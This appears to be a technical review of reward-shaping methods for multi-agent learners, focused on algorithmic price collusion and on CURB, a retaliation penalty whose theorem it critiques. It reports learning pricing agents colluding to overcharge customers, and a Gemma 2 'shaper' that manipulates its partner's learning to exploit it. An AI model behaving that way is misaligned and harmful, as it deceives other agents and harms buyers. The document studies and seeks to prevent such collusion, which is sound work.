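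All of this depends on both players agreeing about which equilibrium is better. In the sellers' one-shot game, a seller rewarded with the sum of both sellers' earnings always prices high, as it would under difference rewards. A selfish rival will therefore undercut it every time, earning 4 while the high-priced seller earns nothing. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn of this risk in prisoner's dilemma-type games.

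### Aversion to inequality, and gifts

Some later methods tried to make cooperation less dependent on good will. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a model of human fairness from behavioural economics. In a group of $N$ agents, agent $i$ receives

$$r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

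The $\alpha$ term penalizes an agent for earning less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and the $\beta$ term penalizes it for earning more, which they compare to guilt. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the prosocial weight above.) In games with many steps, agents earn rewards at different moments, so the method compares running averages of recent rewards.

Groups of five agents played two games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and a patch never recovers once the agents strip it bare. Agents in both games can fine one another, which reduces the fining agent's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games.

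The guilt penalty worked in Cleanup, where two of the five agents ended up doing most of the cleaning. The envy penalty worked in Harvest, where a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining those who took too many. Neither penalty helped when the experimenters delayed it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the penalties work partly because they arrive as soon as an agent takes too much, long before the damage to the apple supply shows up.

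Both solutions had drawbacks. The fines in Harvest used up a large part of what the group gained. Hughes and colleagues call guilty agents "quite exploitable", and groups did well in Cleanup only when most of their agents had the guilt penalty. In the stag hunt, envy would make matters worse, because a lone stag hunter would suffer from both its partner's success and its own failure. With an envy weight of 5, the best value in Hughes and colleagues' search, the threshold for hunting stag rises from 3/4 to about 0.95.

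Fairness between sellers can harm customers. A seller that undercuts in the one-shot game earns 4 while its rival earns 0, so a guilt weight of $\beta$ reduces its reward to $4 - 4\beta$. If $\beta$ is above 1/4, this is less than the 3 it would earn by also pricing high. High prices then become an equilibrium even between sellers who meet only once and so cannot retaliate.

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) leaves the agents selfish and adds an action that transfers part of an agent's reward to the other agent. In a one-shot game, an agent always earns more by not giving, so no agent gives at equilibrium and the original game's equilibria stay the same. Gifting can therefore have an effect only during training.

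In the stag hunt, two stag hunters earn 2 each and a forager earns 1. The table shows how often pairs of deep Q-learners reached the stag equilibrium in 1,024 runs, with an optional gift of 10.

| Loss from hunting alone | Belief needed to hunt stag | Success without gifts | Success with gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/4 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| 6 | 7/8 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| 10 | 11/12 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

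Gifts helped when the penalty for hunting alone was large and slightly hurt when it was not. Wang and colleagues explain the benefit as a reduction in risk, since an early gift can offset the loss from hunting alone. That can't be the full explanation, because an agent receives the same gift whether it hunts or forages. Another likely reason is that a learner that happens to be hunting when a gift arrives credits the gift to hunting. Most runs still ended at the worse equilibrium, and with four players the success rate rose only from 5.1% to 7.4%.

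In repeated games, gifts can create new equilibria, because an agent can make its behaviour depend on receiving one. Conditional gifts could help two hunters trust each other, but between sellers they would mean one firm paying its competitor to keep prices up.

### Shaping what a partner learns

Opponent shaping can lead even selfish agents to a better outcome. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version, LOLA.

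Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the numbers that determine the two agents' behaviour, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected returns. An ordinary learner changes $\theta^1$ in the direction that raises $V^1$, as if $\theta^2$ were fixed. But its partner is about to take a learning step of its own, $\eta\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step, and the direction of that step depends on $\theta^1$. LOLA takes this into account by adding a second term:

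$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,\bigl(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\bigr)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the agent's own step size, $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ measures how much the agent gains if its partner changes, and $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ measures how far the agent can influence that change.

The stag hunt shows the effect in numbers. Let the agent hunt stag with probability $p$ and its partner with probability $q$, and treat these probabilities as $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$. The agent's expected return is $4pq + 3(1-p)$, so the ordinary term is $4q - 3$. The agent gains $4p$ for each unit by which $q$ rises, and each unit of $p$ adds 4 to its partner's incentive to raise $q$. The full update is therefore proportional to

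$$(4q - 3) + 16\eta p$$

At $p = q = 1/2$ this equals $-1 + 8\eta$. If the partner's learning step $\eta$ is larger than 1/8, the agent moves towards stag, although hare would give it a higher payoff against the partner's current behaviour.

The second term is zero in the sellers' one-shot game because undercutting gains a seller exactly 1 whatever its rival does, so neither seller can influence the other's incentive. Shaping needs a repeated game, in which a partner can learn to respond to the agent's earlier actions.

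Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Pairs of ordinary learners lost an average of 1.98 per round, while pairs of LOLA agents lost 1.06. In 81% of the LOLA runs, the agents learned a version of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes this result as self-interested agents learning policies that lead to "socially optimal outcomes". That description is accurate if only the two players' payoffs count, but if the players are competing sellers, tit-for-tat harms buyers by keeping prices high.

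LOLA also did better than an ordinary learner when the two were paired, losing 1.28 per round while its partner lost 1.54. The ordinary learner was still better off than it would have been with another ordinary learner, but an agent could use the same ability more aggressively. LOLA is also limited in practice because it requires its partner's parameters and learning rule, or estimates of them, and looks only one learning step ahead.

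In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) removed some of these limits and applied shaping to language models. They trained pairs of copies of Gemma 2, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, to play repeated games by producing a single word or letter for each move. An ordinary learner remembered the last round and updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper played five episodes with its partner before updating, and kept a running count of all outcomes. Because its reward covered all five episodes, it could gain from moves that lowered its reward at first but changed what its partner learned. It didn't need access to its partner's parameters.

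Their prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the two sellers' game. Their stag hunt is easier than the one above because two hare hunters earn only 1 each.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

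In the stag hunt, 90% of the runs with two ordinary learners ended with both hunting hare. With a shaper, the runs consistently ended with both hunting stag.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper used the same skill against its partner. It began by cooperating often, cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and then slowly stopped cooperating almost entirely. The partner ended with 0.10 per round, although it could have secured at least 1 by always defecting. Results were similar for partners that started less cooperative. In a control experiment, an ordinary learner received a count of past outcomes within each episode, and both players went back to earning 1, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the exploitation.

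For the last row, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left its partner's payoffs alone. Every run then ended in cooperation. They also considered a more obvious prosocial reward, the sum of both players' payoffs, but this moved the equilibrium to an outcome in which the shaper cooperates and its partner defects.

The two rewards differ in what the shaper does when its partner defects. Under the sum, cooperating always earns the shaper 2 more than defecting, so it keeps cooperating whatever its partner does, and the partner has no reason to cooperate. With the bonus, the shaper gains by cooperating with a cooperator but still does better by defecting against a defector, so a partner that defects risks losing the shaper's cooperation. Giving an agent a larger share of its partner's payoff can therefore produce less cooperation than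 a reward that leaves it willing to defect against a defector.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) offers evidence that agents can cooperate without being easy to exploit. The study used Advantage Alignment, another opponent-shaping method, to train a 7-billion-parameter model. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with a partner that always cooperated, but defected against one that always defected.

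If we read the prisoner's dilemma as the sellers' game, a shaper leaves customers worse off whether it exploits its partner or cooperates with it. Two ordinary learners both price low, and customers get 6. When the shaper exploits its partner, one seller prices low and the other high, and customers get 3. When the shaper gets its partner to cooperate, both price high and customers get nothing.

### What two considerate sellers charge

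We can use the standard pricing game from the section on overcharging to work out how much weight the reward would need to give customers. In that game, two sellers each have a cost of $c = 1$, the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. Suppose each seller's agent receives a reward equal to both firms' profits plus $w$ times consumer surplus.

Let both sellers charge $p$, and let $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_0$ be the shares of potential customers who buy from the first seller, from the second and from neither. Let $\mu$ stand for 0.25, the price-sensitivity number in the demand formula. If the first seller raises its price very slightly, its reward changes in four ways. Each is given here per unit of the price increase:

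- Its existing buyers pay more, which adds $q_1$ to its profit.
- It loses $q_1(1-q_1)/\mu$ buyers, each worth $p - c$.
- The second seller gains $q_1q_2/\mu$ of these buyers, each also worth $p - c$.
- Consumer surplus falls by $q_1$, which costs the agent $wq_1$.

Since $1 - q_1 - q_2 = q_0$, the sellers together lose only the buyers who give up on both products. The total change is

$$q_1\left[\,1 - \frac{(p-c)\,q_0}{\mu} - w\,\right]$$

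At the best price this is zero, so

$$1 - \frac{(p-c)\,q_0}{\mu} = w$$

If $w = 0$, the equation gives $p = 1.925$, the monopoly price. At that price, 27% of potential customers buy nothing, and $0.925 \times 0.27$ is 0.25, which equals $\mu$ as the equation requires. Two sellers who fully value each other's profit therefore charge the same price as a monopolist, without needing retaliation, messages or a long memory.

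At the competitive price of 1.473, 5.7% of potential customers buy nothing. The left side of the equation is $1 - 0.473 \times 0.0573/0.25$, or about 0.89. The agents must therefore value a customer's gain at 89% of a firm's merely to restore the price that ordinary selfish competition would have produced. Solving the equation for other weights gives:

| Weight on customers ($w$) | Price | Potential customers who buy nothing |
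|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.925 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 1.856 | 22% |
| 0.50 | 1.765 | 16% |
| 0.75 | 1.624 | 10% |
| 0.892 | 1.473 | 6% |
| 0.95 | 1.350 | 4% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1% |

A weight of one half sounds generous, but it leaves the price at 1.765, almost exactly where Calvano and colleagues' selfish Q-learners ended up.

The required weight is so high because the reward also counts the rival's profit. When a seller raises its price slightly above the competitive level, its own profit hardly changes. Its customers lose, and 89% of the buyers who leave go to its rival, while the other 11% buy nothing. The rival's gain is also 89% of the customers' loss, so the reward has to give that loss a weight of 0.89 to cancel the gain. With three sellers, 96% of the buyers who leave go to a rival, and the weight has to be 0.96.

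The weight is also hard to set accurately. If a designer aims for a weight of 0.892, the agents charge 1.58 when the designer underestimates the customers' losses by a tenth and 1.22 when the designer overestimates them by a tenth. With any weight above 1, the formula gives no sensible answer, because the agents gain by cutting prices without limit and handing the firms' money to customers.

### Counting customers but not the rival

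A designer can avoid most of this problem by leaving the rival's profit out of the reward. Suppose each agent receives its own firm's profit plus $w$ times consumer surplus. If the sellers compete only once, any positive $w$ now brings the price below 1.473.

Repeated competition is harder, because the agents might still learn to keep prices high together. Whether they gain from this depends on $w$. Each agent's reward includes the customers' payoff once, so the sum of the two rewards includes it twice, and the price that is best for the two agents together solves the equation above with $2w$ in place of $w$. At $w = 0.49$ that price is 1.25, which is also the price the agents reach by competing, so they have no joint reason to charge more.

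This would lower the firms' joint profit from 0.45 under ordinary competition to 0.24 at a price of 1.25. The calculation also covers only the agents' incentives, so agents could still overcharge because they misjudge the value of a price cut.

If only the first firm adopts such a reward, its agent counts half of consumer surplus while the second firm's agent counts only its own profit. When they compete once, the first firm charges 1.30 and the second charges 1.40. Consumer surplus rises from 0.72 to 0.84. The first firm's profit falls from 0.22 to 0.17, and the second firm's falls to 0.15.

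Exploitation is therefore less of a problem here than it was between prosocial partners. An agent that values its rival's profit leaves room for the rival to undercut it, whereas one that values customers prices aggressively and, in this example, earns more than its selfish rival. But it still earns less than before, so the firm has no commercial reason to adopt the reward.

### Counting what happens to others later

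Today's consumer surplus may leave out much of what matters to customers. A very low price benefits them now, but if it drives the other seller out of business, they may face a monopolist next year. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) studied agents whose reward includes the future returns of others.

In their setup, one agent learns a task while others wait to use the same environment. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward and an extra term:

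$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V(s')$ is the total reward another party can expect when starting from the state the agent left behind. The designer may not know who comes next or what they will try to do, so the formula averages over several possible functions $V$, weighted by their probabilities $P(V)$. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's own reward and other parties' expected rewards, respectively.

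The first tests took place in a simulated shared kitchen, where every step reduces an agent's reward by 1. An ordinary agent making a salad left the fridge open, which spoiled the food and made the next agent's task impossible. An agent with the extra reward term took one more step to close the door. In another case, it used one extra step to turn on an oven it did not need, which saved the next agent two steps.

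Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared this with an earlier method in which an agent protects its own ability to carry out future tasks. An agent using the earlier method also closed the fridge, but the method failed when the next user had different needs. A tall agent put the salt on a high shelf, where a shorter one took longer to reach it. An agent without allergies cleaned up after cooking with peanuts but did not disinfect the kitchen, so an agent with an allergy could not cook there. A reward has to reflect other people's needs, which may differ from the agent's.

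Too much weight on others can also be wasteful. In a second environment, agents used a shared key to enter a factory and build boxes. With no weight on others ($\alpha_2 = 0$), the first agent left without returning the key, so the next could build nothing. A small positive weight was enough to make the first agent return the key, which barely reduced its own reward. At high weights, it also carried materials to the factory for the next agent, which reduced its own reward so much that the two agents' average reward fell.

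The extra term can also give the agent a reason never to finish. The agent receives this term only when it finishes, so it may delay finishing if its actions have left others badly off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that this can't happen under certain conditions, including a penalty for every step and no discounting.

In the kitchen, the other parties act only after the first agent has finished, and they follow fixed policies. A pricing agent's customers, by contrast, buy in every period, and its rival keeps learning. Estimating customers' future welfare would therefore require predicting how the rival's prices will change, the same difficulty that makes learning alongside other agents unstable.

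### Measuring the welfare of outsiders

Computing any of these rewards requires knowing someone else's payoff. In simulated games, the experimenter can read it from the program, but real agents rarely have this access. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which aims to infer from agents' behaviour how much weight they put on one another's rewards, assumes that the agents know those rewards. It calls this reasonable when "familiar individuals interact", but competing firms seldom share such information with each other.

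Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained simulated agents that had to keep an internal state, such as an energy level, within a healthy range. The agents could learn to infer a partner's internal state from its visible expressions if the two were built similarly, but they helped only when the partner's distress also worsened their own state. This suggests that giving a pricing agent data about its customers would not lower prices, and might even help it charge more, unless the customers' losses also entered its reward.

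In the pricing game, the missing information is how much customers value each product. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022) considers a platform that wants to maximise consumer surplus but may not know this. It suggests a substitute that needs only the prices of the products on display:

$$\mu \log \sum_j e^{-p_j/\mu}$$

The substitute rises when prices fall or when the platform shows more products. In the paper's simulations, training with it still produced optimal policies for the platform.

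A platform that maximises only consumer surplus can use any measure that ranks outcomes correctly, but a reward that trades customers' gains against profits also needs a measure with the right scale. The substitute ignores the option of buying nothing, so it slightly overstates how much customers lose from a price increase. In the two-seller game with shared profits, a weight of 0.84 on the substitute would restore the competitive price, compared with 0.89 on true consumer surplus. The difference is small here because few customers buy nothing at the competitive price. It would be larger for a product that many people can do without. A designer who lacks the data to calculate consumer surplus would also lack the data to correct the weight.

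Consumer surplus is also limited as a measure of welfare because it counts benefits in money, so a person who can pay more for a medicine counts for more than a poorer person who needs it just as much. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues raise this problem in a more general form, noting that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. Adjusting the weights can correct for this, but someone has to decide how to adjust them.

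### Choosing whom to count

Even with perfect measurements, the outcome depends on how the reward combines different people's interests. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with six agents who take turns playing with a doll. The first agent decides where to leave it. If its reward includes the others' average future return, it leaves the doll close to the majority. If the reward includes only the return of whoever will be worst off, it leaves the doll closer to the most distant agent. If the reward only penalises making others worse off than they were at the start, the agent returns the doll to its original place, because any other location would inconvenience someone.

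Similar choices arise with prices. A change may lower prices for most customers but raise them for those in remote areas. A reward based on the average payoff would favour the change if the majority gains enough. A rule that protects the worst off might forbid it, and a rule against making anyone worse off would block it if even one customer loses. The last rule also leaves existing harm in place, because it gives an agent no credit for lowering prices that were already at the monopoly level when training started.

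Giving people different weights can leave some of them worse off. In another of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' examples, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden, and its owner loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. The first agent takes the shortest path if it gives the owner no weight, and walks around the garden if it gives the owner a weight of 1. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 of its own reward to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too. The agent counts the third agent's reward as fully as its own, but the owner's interests now outweigh both. Without the extra weight, giving up 50 to prevent a loss of 20 would not be worthwhile.

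A seller's reward that includes its customers still leaves out other people. A lower price may also harm the firm's workers, its suppliers and the people who live near its factory. A designer can add these groups one at a time, each with a measure of its welfare and a weight, but whoever sets the weights also decides whose losses count. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that someone could use the same formula to reduce others' welfare on purpose. A negative weight would reward a pricing agent for its rival's or customers' losses.

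## Penalising retaliation between agents

A reward that counts customers' losses requires an estimate of those losses. Retaliation is easier to observe, because a record of both sellers' prices shows how each responded when the other cut its price. In September 2026, Sivachandran and Paleja proposed penalising retaliation in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*. Their method, CURB ("Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection"), brought simulated sellers down to the competitive price in almost every run, but the theorem behind it doesn't explain why it works.

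### Simple penal codes

CURB builds on a result from Abreu's *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988). Abreu proved that if an equilibrium can sustain some path of play in a repeated game, so can a simpler plan with one path that everyone follows at first and one punishment path for each player. Players don't need a different punishment for every possible breach. Whenever a player leaves the current path, everyone switches to the start of that player's punishment path. The plan is a simple penal code if following it is in each player's interest after every possible history, including during a punishment.

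The Pavlov strategy punishes a price cut with one day of low prices. If a seller does not price low on that day, Pavlov prescribes another low day.

A plan of this kind holds together if no player can gain by leaving any of its paths for a single day:

$$\text{gain from deviating today} \;\le\; \gamma\,\bigl(V^{\text{continue}} - V^{\text{punish}}\bigr)$$

Here $V^{\text{continue}}$ is what the player would earn from tomorrow on if it did not deviate, and $V^{\text{punish}}$ is what it earns on its punishment path. With the sellers' payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, undercutting gains 1 today. Continuing is worth 30 and Pavlov's punishment path is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 30 = 28$, so the loss is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. This exceeds the gain, so the plan holds. If the sellers respond to a cut with low prices forever, the punishment path is worth 10 and the loss is 18.

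One punishment per player is enough when the players move at the same time. Mailath, Nocke and White (2004), in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, showed that one may not be enough when players take turns within each period. In one of their examples, a player can break the agreement in two ways. Deterring one breach requires a later payoff of 3 to 4 for both players, because the second player needs a reward for its part in the punishment. Deterring the other requires a payoff of at most 2, so no single punishment deters both.

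Sivachandran and Paleja assume that colluding Q-learners have learned a simple penal code. They call this a modelling assumption and base it on the price wars that Calvano and colleagues observed after forced price cuts. The assumption is strong because a simple penal code must be in each agent's interest after every history, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that the learned strategies rarely met this condition even in the original experiments.

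### Measuring retaliation

To detect retaliation, CURB compares how a seller prices after its rival has cooperated with how it prices after its rival has defected. Suppose a seller chooses among three prices with these probabilities:

| Seller's price today | Rival kept its price up yesterday | Rival cut its price yesterday | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Middle | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
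| Low | 10% | 70% | 60 points |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, here $(0.7 + 0.1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7$. It is 0 if the seller behaves the same way in both cases and 1 if the two sets of prices do not overlap. It does not measure how far apart the prices are, so a seller that always responds to a cut by lowering its price one cent scores 1, the same as a seller that starts a price war.

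Sivachandran and Paleja proved that a simple penal code that sustains anything other than one-shot Nash play can't keep this distance close to zero. A seller can punish its rival only by changing its own prices. If its price probabilities shift by a distance of $TV$, the rival's expected earnings change by at most $TV$ times the gap between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. To impose a given loss, the distance must therefore be at least

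$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,(V^{\text{continue}} - V^{\text{punish}})}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

The numerator is the loss from punishment expressed as an average per day. In the two-seller game, where payoffs run from 0 to 4, permanent low prices cost a seller 2 a day, so $\varepsilon^* = 0.5$. Pavlov's punishment averages only 0.2 a day, so $\varepsilon^* = 0.05$. (In both cases the actual distance is 1, because the seller always prices high after cooperation and always prices low after a cut.)

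### The penalty and the theorem

CURB subtracts the distance, multiplied by a penalty strength $\lambda$, from the seller's reward:

$$r_j^{\text{shaped}} = r_j - \lambda \cdot TV_j$$

The penalty applies in every period to a seller that would change its price if its rival defected, even when the rival is not defecting. A seller that always charges the same price incurs no penalty.

The main result, Theorem 1, concerns outcomes at which Q-learning could settle and which form a simple penal code. If $\lambda$ is above a threshold $\lambda^*$, no such outcome includes punishment. The threshold is

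$$\lambda^* = \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\varepsilon^* - 2m}$$

where $m$ is the largest share of cases in which the method mistakes cooperation for defection or the reverse. The proof compares a retaliating seller with a copy that responds to a cut exactly as it responds to cooperation. The copy pays no penalty, which saves it at least $\lambda\varepsilon^*$ per period if the method makes no mistakes. At worst, it earns the lowest possible payoff every period while the retaliating seller earns the highest. If the saving exceeds even that difference, retaliation can't be the best policy.

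The theorem doesn't guarantee low prices. Two sellers that charge the monopoly price whatever the other does never retaliate, so they incur no penalty. Sivachandran and Paleja acknowledge this problem and add the synthetic experiences described below to deal with it. The theorem also doesn't show that learning converges, and it covers only two agents whose exact price probabilities are available to the method.

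### How the algorithm works

In practice, CURB estimates the distance from a record of the last 500 pairs of prices. It needs a rule for deciding which prices count as defection, and the experiments used the median: a price is a defection if it is below the middle value of that seller's recent prices. Each period then goes as follows:

1. Each seller picks a price by ordinary Q-learning, and everyone observes the prices and profits.
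2. For each seller, the algorithm sorts the rival's recorded prices into cooperation and defection, and compares the prices that the seller charged one period later.
3. It ignores the result unless the seller charged less, on average, after its rival's low prices than after its high ones.
4. It subtracts $\lambda$ times the distance from the seller's profit and updates the Q-table. With several rivals, it uses the largest distance.

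Every 100 periods, the algorithm also adds five synthetic experiences to each seller's learning. In each one, the seller undercuts rivals that keep their prices up and receives the profit this would have earned. Sivachandran and Paleja call this belief injection. It is meant to raise the seller's estimate of the value of undercutting.

The median rule can be applied without knowing the competitive price, but early in training, when prices are random, it classifies about half of them as defections. The estimate is also noisy. Two samples of 250 prices drawn at random from the same 15 options differ by about 0.13 on average, so sellers can be penalised for retaliation that didn't happen. If both sellers' costs fell, a seller that lowered its price a day after its rival would also appear to be retaliating.

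CURB's penalty needs only rivals' observed actions, as Sivachandran and Paleja emphasise, but its synthetic experiences require more information. The seller also has to know what an undercut would have earned, which the experiments calculated directly from the demand formula. A real firm would have to estimate this, and if its model of demand were poor, it could train its agent to misjudge the value of undercutting.

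### What the experiments found

The main tests used Calvano and colleagues' pricing game, with 20 runs of three million periods for each setting. Profits are measured as a share of one firm's monopoly profit, so a penalty strength of 0.2 can cost a seller at most a fifth of that profit per period.

Without CURB, two sellers reached a profit index of 0.88. A penalty strength $\lambda$ of 0.05 made little difference and 0.1 lowered the index partway, while 0.2 and 0.5 brought it almost to zero. Sivachandran and Paleja also tested each component alone. The penalty at $\lambda = 0.2$ without synthetic experiences reduced the index only partly, and synthetic experiences without the penalty left it close to 0.88.

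CURB was also compared with two rules that let a platform decide which seller customers see. Price-directed prominence favours the seller with the lower current price, and the dynamic version also uses past prices.

| Training | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Profit index | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.814 | 1.824 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Price-directed prominence | 1.446 | 1.720 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
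| Dynamic version | 1.516 | 1.567 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| CURB, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 1.473 | 1.475 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CURB, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1.473 | 1.475 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The profit index overstates how much the platform rules helped customers. After training under the first rule, one seller charged slightly less than the competitive price of 1.473 and the other charged 1.72. Average profits stayed low, but customers who preferred the second seller's product still paid about 17% more than the competitive price.

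The comparison also favours CURB because the researchers trained sellers under each platform rule and then tested them without it, whereas a real platform would keep its rule in place. CURB's results come from the last tenth of training, with the penalty and the synthetic experiences still running. The researchers did not test whether prices stay low after a firm switches CURB off and its agents keep learning.

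With three sellers, $\lambda = 0.2$ reduced collusion only partly, while $\lambda = 0.5$ brought the profit index close to zero. When deep Q-networks set the prices instead of tables, CURB reduced collusion substantially at every tested strength.

In another test, two firms chose quantities instead of prices, and the market price was 200 minus their total output. Competing firms produce about 67 units each, and the price is about 67. Firms that share a monopoly produce 50 each and the price is 100, which raises their joint profit by about 1,100 and costs customers about 3,900. In this test, producing more than the median quantity counts as a defection. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the profit index fell to zero. An older remedy, hiding rivals' exact quantities from the firms, reduced it only partly.

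Sivachandran and Paleja also replaced total variation distance with Jensen–Shannon divergence. This reduced collusion less at the same $\lambda$, and even less when the divergence was not rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The result may be weak evidence about which measure detects retaliation better, because the same $\lambda$ meant a weaker penalty. The rescaled divergence is never larger than total variation distance, and the original version is smaller still.

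### The tested penalties are below the threshold

Since $\varepsilon^*$ can't exceed 1, $\lambda^*$ can't be smaller than the gap between the highest and lowest possible profits. In the pricing game, a seller earns most, 0.427 per potential customer, by charging about 1.68 when its rival charges the maximum of 1.97. It earns least, 0.091, by charging 1.97 when its rival charges the minimum of 1.43. Dividing the gap by the monopoly profit of 0.3375 gives 1.0. (An appendix to the CURB paper lists the cost of production as zero, but the competitive price of 1.473 in its results implies a cost of 1, which this calculation uses.)

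The threshold is therefore at least 1.0 even for the most severe punishment imaginable, and the largest penalty strength in the experiments was 0.5. Realistic punishments require much more:

| Punishment | $\varepsilon^*$ | $\lambda^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe imaginable | 1 | 1.0 |
| Competitive prices forever, after collusion at the monopoly price | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Typical response of trained Q-learners | 0.03 | about 30 |

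The last row uses a measurement by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who found that the aftermath of a forced price cut reduced the seller's discounted profit by 0.208 on average. These responses may not form a penal code, but they show the scale of the problem. With punishments this mild, the theorem would also require the median rule to err less than about 1.5% of the time.

Profits vary less in the quantity game, so the threshold is lower there. But if the firms share the monopoly profit and respond to overproduction by returning permanently to competitive quantities, $\lambda^*$ is still about 0.7, so the theorem doesn't explain the success at 0.5 in that game either. The paper's statement of the algorithm requires $\lambda$ to exceed $\lambda^*$, but its experiments don't meet this condition.

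### How Q-learning would respond to the penalty

A larger penalty would not close the gap. In the theorem, the distance is a property of a seller's whole policy, so the penalty is the same in every state and for every action. Q-learning chooses between actions by comparing their values, and subtracting the same amount from every value does not change the comparison.

In the two-seller game, suppose both sellers respond to a price cut with low prices forever, and $\lambda$ is 10, above the threshold of 8 for this case. The penalty takes 10 a day from each seller, which lowers the value of every action by a discounted total of 100. After a day of high prices, the value of another high price falls from 30 to −70, and that of undercutting from 13 to −87. After a cut, the value of pricing low falls from 10 to −90, and that of pricing high from 9 to −91. The ranking of actions doesn't change, so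 the seller still prices high after high prices and still retaliates after a cut. It would do much better by pricing high every day, which would earn 30 with no penalty, but the table doesn't compare whole policies.

The retaliating strategy therefore remains a resting point for Q-learning however large $\lambda$ is, which the theorem is supposed to rule out. As stated in the proof, the penalty leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The proof then assumes that Q-learning finds the best policy under the shaped reward. This holds for a lone learner whose reward depends only on the state and action, but not when the reward also depends on the policy. For a learner that did compare whole policies, $\lambda^*$ would be far larger than necessary. Two sellers who never undercut each other never carry out their threats, so giving up those threats would not reduce their profits, and even a tiny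 penalty would be enough to make them do so.

*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) addresses the related problem of goals that depend nonlinearly on how often an agent takes each action in each state. No fixed reward can express such a goal, and the paper concludes that standard value-based methods, such as Q-learning, cannot be applied. Its method instead adjusts the policy directly, using a reward that is recalculated as the policy changes. A version of CURB built this way could penalise a seller for the particular responses that make its behaviour retaliatory.

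In the experiments, unlike in the proof, the estimate of the distance changes as new prices enter the record, but it gives only a weak signal about any one action. If the record contains 250 defections, one more act of retaliation changes the distance by at most 1/250. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the resulting penalty is at most 0.0008, compared with a gain of about 0.1 from undercutting once. The signal becomes stronger late in training, when the record contains only a few price cuts.

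The penalty may have a larger effect by making familiar prices less attractive. Q-learning updates only the entry for the price the seller just charged. If the measured distance stays at 0.3 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the seller loses 0.06 a period, and with a discount factor of 0.95 the entries it keeps using eventually fall by up to 1.2. Entries for prices it hasn't charged for a long time don't change. A one-period price cut costs a typical trained seller only about 0.5 in the same units, so the penalty could make neglected prices look better than the usual one. The seller would then keep trying other prices until its behaviour no longer registered as retaliation.

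If that is the mechanism, an equally large penalty unrelated to retaliation might also lower prices for a while. None of the listed experiments includes this control.

### Whether retaliation keeps prices high

Recent audits differ on how much of the overcharging depends on retaliation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found no sign that sellers enforce high prices through punishment. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) concluded that Q-learners learn to punish in the same pricing game, though not in a trading game. Frick, who used neural networks, found retaliation in every run where a price cut was unprofitable and in about a fifth of the runs where it was profitable.

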